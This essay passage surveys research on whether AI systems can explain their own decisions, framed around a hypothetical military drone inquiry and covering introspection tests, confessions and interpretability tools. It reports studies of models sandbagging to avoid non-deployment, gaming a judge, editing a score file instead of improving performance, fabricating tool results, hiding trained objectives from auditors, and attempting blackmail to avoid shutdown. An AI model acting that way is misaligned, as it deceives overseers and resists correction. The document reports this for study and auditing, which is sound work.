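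The investigator may instead give the record to a fresh copy of the model. If the record is a summary, or lacks the images, the copy can only infer why a planner might have turned, as an officer who was not there would. Feeding exactly the same inputs to exactly the same model would largely recreate the original activations, so an army that wants more than inference has to store the raw inputs and the model itself.

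If the record is gone, the model has no information about the flight or that building, because ordinary use does not change its weights. It can still write a sensible answer from what it learned in training about drones and threats, but that answer would fit almost any drone.

Even with a full transcript, the operator may be asking about something that never existed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. If the model picks its words without randomness until that last answer, every repetition of the game reaches the final question in the same state. So if the model answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it had not already settled on either number.

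Shkolnikov argues that a model can likewise come up with its reasons late, by composing an explanation for a choice that is already in the transcript. Suppose the drone's planner gave the detour a 60% probability and the road 40%, and a random draw picked the route. If asked afterwards, the planner could give a good reason for whichever route is in the transcript, without mentioning how close the choice was.

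### How well people report their reasons

People also explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and people cited nonexistent differences between the stockings. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

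*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), an essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks, describes another experiment. Students memorised a list of word pairs and then named a laundry detergent. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" named Tide about twice as often as the others, but said they chose it because they liked the box or because their mother used it.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then asked why, sometimes after secretly swapping the photographs. According to Wu, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Kovite gives 25% for what seems to be the same experiment, perhaps because she includes people who mentioned the swap only later. The effect, called choice blindness, is weaker for moral and political attitudes, where people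 noticed 33–50% of the changes.

Wu repeated the test with 50 people who compared answers written by AI. Wu swapped each person's chosen answer for the rejected one four times, and participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

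These were mostly trivial choices between similar things, so they may exaggerate how badly people explain decisions that matter to them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies of choices such as which home to rent. The researchers worked out from people's choices how they had decided, then compared this with what people reported. Accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and it was higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Kovite also notes that people can identify an influence if it was noticeable and they find it plausible that it would affect them. A soldier might therefore report correctly that he fired because he saw a rifle, but not that a remark at the morning briefing had made him expect one.

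### Are machines easier to explain than soldiers?

Kovite cites evidence that people decide through fast, unconscious processes and use conscious reasoning to justify their decisions afterwards. She uses it to answer a common objection to military AI, that commanders can find out why a soldier acted but not why an algorithm did. If engineers can build algorithms that explain their decisions, commanders might get more accurate explanations from machines than from soldiers.

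Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to escalate a false warning of an American nuclear attack. He said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, the warning system was new, the message had passed verification suspiciously fast, and ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably mattered more than any of these reasons.

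An inquiry could check much of what Petrov said. Records would show how many missiles the system had reported and whether radar had detected them. But they would show only that his reasons justified his decision, not that he acted because of them. To test that, someone would have to remove his distrust of the new system and present him with the same alarm again. Kovite's theory about Petrov's gut feeling is just as hard to test.

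The investigator can run that experiment on the drone as a counterfactual test. This supports Kovite's conclusion, but the advantage comes from the reruns, so a machine that can only talk about its reasons lacks it. If the army has lost the transcript or replaced the model, the investigator is left with an explanation that he cannot test and that is not based on any memory of the act. Kovite also compares actual people with the explainable machines that designers hope to build.

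Unlike a soldier, a machine also cannot be held answerable for what it did. An inquiry can question a soldier under oath, confront him with other witnesses and punish him for lying. He may also be answerable for firing even if he cannot explain why he did. None of this applies to a planner. Legal obligations fall on persons, so the people who built, approved, ordered or supervised the drone are answerable. An accurate explanation from the machine could help an inquiry find out which of them made the mistake, but it would not make the machine answerable instead of them.

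### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Interviewing a model helps an inquiry only if it produces something that a competent outsider could not get from the same record. Wu's tests show that a model's apparent memory can depend heavily on the text in its context. Fifteen models chose between two answers, and an experimenter then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. When their written reasoning was still in context, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1–33% of the time. When the first reply contained the choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted the false claim significantly more often, while six still almost never accepted it.

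*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers asked models what they would do in hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of their answer would be. Without training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour on new tasks 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

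The method failed when a prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and a flight plan is more like a story than a single character. A model might also succeed by silently working out its answer and reading off the second character, which requires it to work out what it would do but not why.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had no advantage in predicting itself, which also counts against private self-knowledge.

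Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a standard that suits an inquiry, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than a third party could using no more computation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had accepted a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, as a minimal case of introspection. Song and colleagues tested this and found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

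Some of the evidence is positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, although this ability does not carry over simply from one model or task to another. An army therefore could not assume that an untested planner had it.

### Detecting an inserted concept

A more direct test changes something inside the model and checks whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word, such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words and used the difference as a pattern for the concept. He told the model that he might insert a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

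A trial counted as a success only if the model both reported an insertion and named the right concept before its own output could have revealed the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. The insertions did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey warns that the rest of a successful answer, such as a description of how the thought felt, may be confabulated.

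In another experiment, closer to the operator's question, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he inserted the concept of bread into its activations for the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have the same effect. The model was therefore using its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, and someone who altered them could make it claim it had intended an act that it had not chosen.

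Later studies disagree about what detection shows. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied insertions by default and detected only 0.3% of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Whether a model denies an insertion may therefore depend on how the investigator introduces the question.

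Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control missing from Lindsey's experiments. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported many of these prompts as inserted thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation by text, they could not reliably tell edited prompts from altered activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They could not run the control on Lindsey's Claude models, and they do not claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. They also cite *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) as evidence that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

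A model can also report its internal state correctly without drawing on that state. Suppose the planner correctly reports a high threat score, but only because the picture shows a radar dish and such pictures usually score high. If the investigator lowers the score without changing the picture, the planner will still report a high score. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that accurate reports can rest on such correlated information, and that training on deliberate changes to the internal signal makes this less common.

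In the newest of these experiments, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) altered a model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple outside program, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the researchers altered the activations a few layers later, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time.

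The probe could find the altered sentence more often than chance even in an untrained network with random weights. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model could report it without having broader access to its own reasoning. The early result also means that a model can contain information it fails to report when asked.

### Training a model to report its weights

An inserted concept is artificial, and an operator would rather know how much the planner cared about novelty. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports of this kind. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini examples of choices by 100 invented characters, each choosing between two options that differed in five attributes. For a character buying a flat, these included its size and ceiling height. Each character chose the option with the higher score:

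score = w₁ × attribute₁ + w₂ × attribute₂ + … + w₅ × attribute₅

The weights w₁ to w₅ were random numbers that never appeared in the examples. After training, the researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and separately asked it to report them. The models could not see their choices when they answered. The correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models without the training on choices gave reports almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about the weights do not explain the trained models' results.

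Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled also improved, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The highest correlation the researchers knew of for people was about 0.80.

The researchers do not claim that the models introspected, because training on the choices might also have taught the models a matching description. For an operator, it matters more that the reports cover only general tendencies. A planner trained this way might report fairly accurately how much weight it usually gives to novelty, but a false position reading might have caused the detour that day.

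### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the main answer.

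Barak and colleagues explain why training a model to confess might work. If a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training favours the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily prove it used the trick by pointing to it, so admitting it earns more reward.

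OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The model was told to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge accepted these answers more and more often, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, not of violations, so the confession rate depends on how often the model broke its instructions. In 1,000 cases, 44 violations would go unconfessed. The model would have confessed to 91% of its violations if there had been 500, but to 56% if there had been only 100. OpenAI attributes almost all these failures to confess to genuine confusion,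 such as over ambiguous instructions. A drone that had misread the boundary of its airspace would therefore probably report, sincerely, that it had stayed inside.

In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that models became much more likely to admit bad behaviour, but seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit, and the motive is what an inquiry into the drone would most want to know.

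Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might give honest answers only to the questions people know to ask. Confessions were often less useful than the chain of thought to a monitor trying to detect the influence of a hint or a bias. They had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcript than about another model's, so it is unclear whether confessions depend on any inside knowledge.

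### Which answers count as evidence

An investigator can use a planner's answer as evidence if they know how often the planner gives that answer when it is true and when it is false. Suppose the army runs 200 practice missions, and in half of them a planted message changes the route. When asked afterwards whether a message influenced it, the planner answers yes in 20 of those 100 missions and in 2 of the other 100. A "yes" is ten times as likely when a message changed the route as when none did. A "no" is only about 1.2 times as likely when no message changed the route (98 missions against 80), so a denial is very weak evidence.

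These rates apply only to the same model, the same kind of question and similar conditions. Some of the practice missions should be misleading, as in the control that Singh and colleagues added. Otherwise, a planner that reports anything unusual as an outside message would look more reliable than it is.

An admission is easiest to use when it refers to something in the record. If the planner reports that it crossed the airspace boundary at 14:03, the investigator can confirm the crossing from the flight track, whether or not the planner can accurately explain its own behaviour. A stated reason, such as "I circled to protect the convoy", is only a lead, however convincing it sounds. The investigator can make it testable by asking what the planner would have done if the convoy had taken another road, and then running that case. If the record is gone, the planner's statements about that flight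 can at most suggest what to test.

The investigator should save the planner's state before asking anything, because each question becomes part of the text the planner uses to answer. He should also avoid suggesting an answer or pressing for one. When the experimenter in Wu's study correctly told models what they had chosen but pressed them to change their minds, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The same answer from ten copies of the planner does not count as ten confirmations, because the copies are not independent.

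## Can the reason be read from inside the system?

The planner produces its answers by the same kind of process as its other text, so an investigator may want evidence that does not depend on those answers. If he has the drone's software, he can examine the computation itself. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model's internal computations represent and do. It mostly works on activations, which a reader cannot understand until some method turns them into a picture, a score, a set of labels or a sentence.

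### Heat maps

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a network's score. The simplest kind computes, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly:

importance of a pixel = size of (change in score / small change in the pixel)

It then colours the most important pixels. The investigator can do this for the frame that received the high threat score. If the colour is mostly on the dark shape on the roof, the shape probably raised the score. If the colour follows the edge of the evening shadow, the low sun may have raised it.

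Some heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, as Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change drastically. Simple gradient maps did change. But guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, gave much the same picture as before, because it largely traces edges in the image. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and some maps again looked similar to those of properly trained networks.

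The investigator can run the first check on the drone by scrambling a copy of its image software. If the scrambled copy produces a map with the same outline of the roof, he should discard the original map. A map that passes can still mislead him, because when a threat score is already near its maximum, a small change to the shape on the roof may barely affect it. The map can then be dark where the evidence is strongest. To detect this, he can cover the shape in the frame with ordinary roofing and score the frame again.

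Even a correct map shows only where the network responded, not what it detected there. Bright pixels on the roof could mean that the network recognised a launcher, or that it gives a high score to any shape it has rarely seen. The map also explains only the threat score. If the planner turned towards the building because the building was unfamiliar, the threat score did not decide the route, and the map does not explain the turn.

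### Linear probes

A probe is a small separate program that looks for one chosen piece of information in a network's activations. To test for novelty, the investigator could record the planner's activations on 1,000 images of familiar roofs and 1,000 of unfamiliar ones. Training then finds weights that separate the two groups:

probe score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + b

The probe is linear because it only multiplies and adds. If it classifies 95% of new images correctly and gives a high score to the activations from just before the drone turned, the investigator has good evidence that the planner's activations contained information about how unfamiliar the roof was.

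He does not yet know whether the planner used that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else, such as dusk, if most of the unfamiliar roofs were filmed in the evening. Some information is easy to extract from any network that processes the image, even an untrained one, as Rubin and colleagues found with altered sentences. He could train a second probe on a copy of the planner with random weights to see how much of the 95% comes from the image alone.

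A probe also detects only features that someone thought to label. A probe trained to detect novelty, for example, would not reveal that the drone favored flat roofs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not require the investigator to choose a question in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

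Each direction is a feature, and almost all the strengths are zero for any one activation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, the features get their labels later, by inspection. Usually a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. For the drone, the labels might include "rooftop equipment", "irregular outline" and "military vehicle".

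The labels can be wrong, and the dictionary has gaps that are hard to predict. If the dictionary has no feature for "unlike other buildings on this road", novelty could have influenced the decision without appearing on the list.

Features can also fail to control the behaviour an investigator wants to explain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers copied the values of five features from one prompt into another, to see whether the model would then give the first prompt's verb the higher probability. This failed on all 512 prompts with standard sparse autoencoders, and worked on about 7% and 9% of them with two modified versions.

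### Attribution graphs and the addition case

An attribution graph is meant to show how one feature led to another for a single input and output, which a list of features does not show. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They remove the weak connections, which leaves a diagram of paths from the prompt to the answer.

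Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

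The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting correct answers. Its training did not require its explanations to match its method. The drone's planner might similarly describe a textbook fuel calculation that it never performed, with no motive to deceive.

Attribution graphs describe the substitute, which may work differently from the original, so researchers have to confirm important paths by changing features in the original. The graphs also don't explain why the network draws on particular earlier words at each point, so in the drone's case, a graph might show that a line in an intelligence report led to the detour without showing why the planner gave weight to that line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained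 researchers still have to interpret carefully.

### Turning activations into words

Newer methods produce text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output. It measures how a small change in one layer affects the final layer, now and later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

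word scores = W × J × activation

where J is the average effect and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. A person would work through the sum in the same order, so the addition case does not represent all arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens.

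The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. More importantly, models can use information that never appears in it. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages whose lines had a fixed width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. A drone that circled flat roofs on thousands of training flights might likewise circle them automatically, with nothing about roofs in the lens.

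Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one word game, a model had to make the user guess "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the goal and the word. An investigator could use an oracle to ask what the drone's planner was looking for. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answers on that text. If so, the investigator would learn only what he could have inferred from the transcript.

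Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

error = average of (original activation − reconstructed activation)²

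The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The method also helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. An investigator could likewise use descriptions of the drone's planner as clues to what to look for in its training data.

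The descriptions also contain false statements. A description of a text about a dynasty, for instance, may name a king whom the text never mentions. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the themes are usually right even when details are wrong, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with more training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that standard training adds more unsupported details while making the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour.

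One reason is that a description can identify an activation without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions of activations with descriptions of other activations, and the true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one to four false claims, the true description scored higher only 56–64% of the time, where 50% is chance. A description of the drone's planner could therefore identify the right road and roof but give the wrong purpose for the detour. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a claim's importance for reconstructing the activation can differ from its importance to the model.

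Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the method helps answer the questions an auditor would ask. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations in these cases sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of the descriptions from honest transcripts suggested that something had been made up.

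Bazzani and Mossing had less success with causes. In this test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen answered incorrectly, a judge had to decide from a description of its activations whether the square had misled it. Several improvements, including a final round of training that rewarded true claims, raised most of their other scores, but none raised this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, reading activations cannot replace rerunning the flight to find out whether the drone would have turned towards a familiar roof.

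### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test these methods by hiding an objective in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a language model that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases, and further training taught it to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The experiment covered both black-box access, where auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access, where they can also examine the model's internal computation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

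Some of the techniques in that audit were simple. Auditors can have a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue text with no conversation around it. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as an assistant may reveal it in these tasks.

Researchers have since tried newer tools on the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words in the Jacobian lens when the model began to answer, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor would have to notice them among others such as "assistant" and "bot". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to an AI auditor, which found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools. It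 could do so even without the training data, which an army might not be able to get from a supplier.

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

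| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatically generated text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automatically generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automatically generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

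The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which use that access, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

Tools for reading a model's internals made a large difference in some cases. One group of models was secretly biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. But sometimes the investigator had the evidence and did not understand it. A model that cheated on programming tests had active features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator responded with general questions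 about puzzles and coding.

These results may make white-box tools look more useful than they would be to an inquiry. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations. A drone's focus on roofs would more likely have developed gradually over its whole training. Karvonen and colleagues found that white-box tools clearly helped with narrowly trained objectives. But the tools added nothing in their tests of ordinary behaviour, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving the tools' prompts and settings.

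### Whether the representation drove the action

Even if a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a written description all show that the planner represented the roof as unfamiliar when it chose the detour, they do not show that this is why it turned. An officer may notice that a house is blue while he searches it for weapons. A model may likewise represent something without acting on it, or use it for a different task. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which Llama-2 models reliably recalled an intermediate fact needed to answer a question but often failed to use it.

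Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference with passages in Spanish. They replaced the representation of "Spanish" in the model's activations with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task, but only some of the tasks depended on it. Similarly, the drone's planner might represent "unfamiliar" and use it only to write its report, while something else caused it to turn.

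Such an intervention tests a counterfactual inside the system. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model as it answered the question about the animal that spins webs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. To rule out that the model's representation of "spider" already contained part of its representation of "8", they also swapped the answers directly. The swaps of intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than the answer swaps, as they should if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

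They also showed why an accurate probe is weak evidence about causes. They built a probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part made up about 10–15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little influence on the model's answer.

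In the drone's case, the investigator could remove the representation of unfamiliarity:

new activation = activation − strength × direction for "unfamiliar"

If removing the representation from the planner reduces the number of detours from 27 in 30 runs to 12, the representation probably helped to cause them. Any disturbance might upset the planner, so the investigator should also try removing an equal amount in a random direction. If that leaves 26 detours, the drop to 12 depended on the particular direction removed.

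A negative result is harder to interpret. If the planner still chose the detour 27 times, it might hold the same information elsewhere, the threat score might have been enough by itself to cause the detour, or the edit might have missed the relevant layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the description of the activation to say "mouse" and turned the edited text back into an activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" only about half the time, and some of its new lines were odd.

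Positive results can also mislead, because an intervention can put a model into a state that would never occur in ordinary use. In AuditBench, models that researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. If the investigator altered the drone's planner and the planner then said it had acted out of curiosity, he should not treat the statement as proof of its motive.

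Interventions can, however, help in testing a machine that recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and often wrote that the scenario was a test. After they removed its representations of words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason it had behaved well. A similar edit might make a drone behave in a replay more as it does in the field.

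A representation can cause an action without being a motive. "Spider" caused the model to answer 8, but spiders were not its goal. Changing the drone's belief that a roof is unfamiliar could stop the detour, and so could changing the value it gives to unfamiliar things. To tell the belief from the goal, the investigator can keep the belief the same and look for an edit that stops the drone from approaching any kind of unfamiliar object on any route. Such an edit would be better evidence that he had found the goal.

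### Systems with explicit goals

Developers can avoid some of this investigation by building a system that stores its goals and plans in a readable form. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. It selects from plans that people have written and switches plans when new information triggers a different one.

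*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this design to a rover that inspects a store of nuclear waste. Neural networks may perform narrow tasks such as recognising objects, but the agent makes the high-level decisions. A second component, the explainer, stores sensor data, beliefs and the event that triggered each plan. If the rover goes to waypoint C instead of B, it can report that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It can also show the operator an image of the obstacle.

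If the drone had this design, its log of the detour might look like this:

| Time | New belief | Source | Rule triggered | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | On assigned route | Satellite positioning | Mission order | Follow road |
| 14:02:31 | Possible threat on roof, score 0.91 | Image network | Inspect if score is above 0.8 | Circle building |
| 14:04:05 | No threat on roof, score 0.34 | Image network | Resume route if score is below 0.5 | Return to road |

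The log distinguishes the reason the drone acted on from other reasons it had. For example, the drone might also have held an intelligence report about the building that did not trigger the plan. The investigator can check this by changing the score to 0.7 and running the agent again. He can also ask about actions the drone has not taken. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, the explainer can test an instruction without carrying it out and report which rule blocks it.

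Because the agent's decisions follow explicit logic, software can also check them exhaustively before a mission. It could prove, for example, that the drone never chooses a route that would leave its airspace according to the information it has. The proof doesn't show that this information is correct. If the drone's positioning is wrong by 80 metres, it could cross the boundary without breaking the rule.

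The same limit applies to the threat score. The log shows that a score of 0.91 triggered the inspection, but not why the image network produced that score. The network may have learned to give unfamiliar shapes high threat scores, even if the agent has no goal of seeking novelty. The drone would then behave as if it were curious, and its log would accurately record a possible threat as the trigger for every detour. The investigator would need heat maps, probes and edited images to find out what raised the score.

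Luckcuck and colleagues describe a design and a worked example, and leave building the system to future work. The design requires all information to pass through the central agent, or at least to reach it at the same time. If the flight controller could turn the drone without sending a record to the agent, the log would be incomplete. Another drawback is that people have to write the plans in advance. A language model can improvise in a situation that nobody foresaw, but if developers use one to choose among the plans, the reason for the choice is again hidden in its activations.

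### Access, computing and military use

An army can test a model's behaviour through the supplier's ordinary service, but gradient-based heat maps, probes and other white-box methods require access to the model itself. If the supplier keeps the weights, the army needs the supplier's cooperation to use these methods, as well as the stored inputs from the flight.

Heat maps and probes need only some runs of the network and a little extra calculation. The Jacobian lens requires measurements from 1,000 prompts, which researchers can make once and reuse. Natural language autoencoders need much more computation. For Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, Bazzani and Mossing trained each autoencoder for 500 rounds, with 256 activations per round and 8 descriptions of each activation, for a total of 1,024,000 descriptions in addition to the preparatory training. Running a trained autoencoder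 on every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so they trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, but averaging weakens any signal that appears in only one place.

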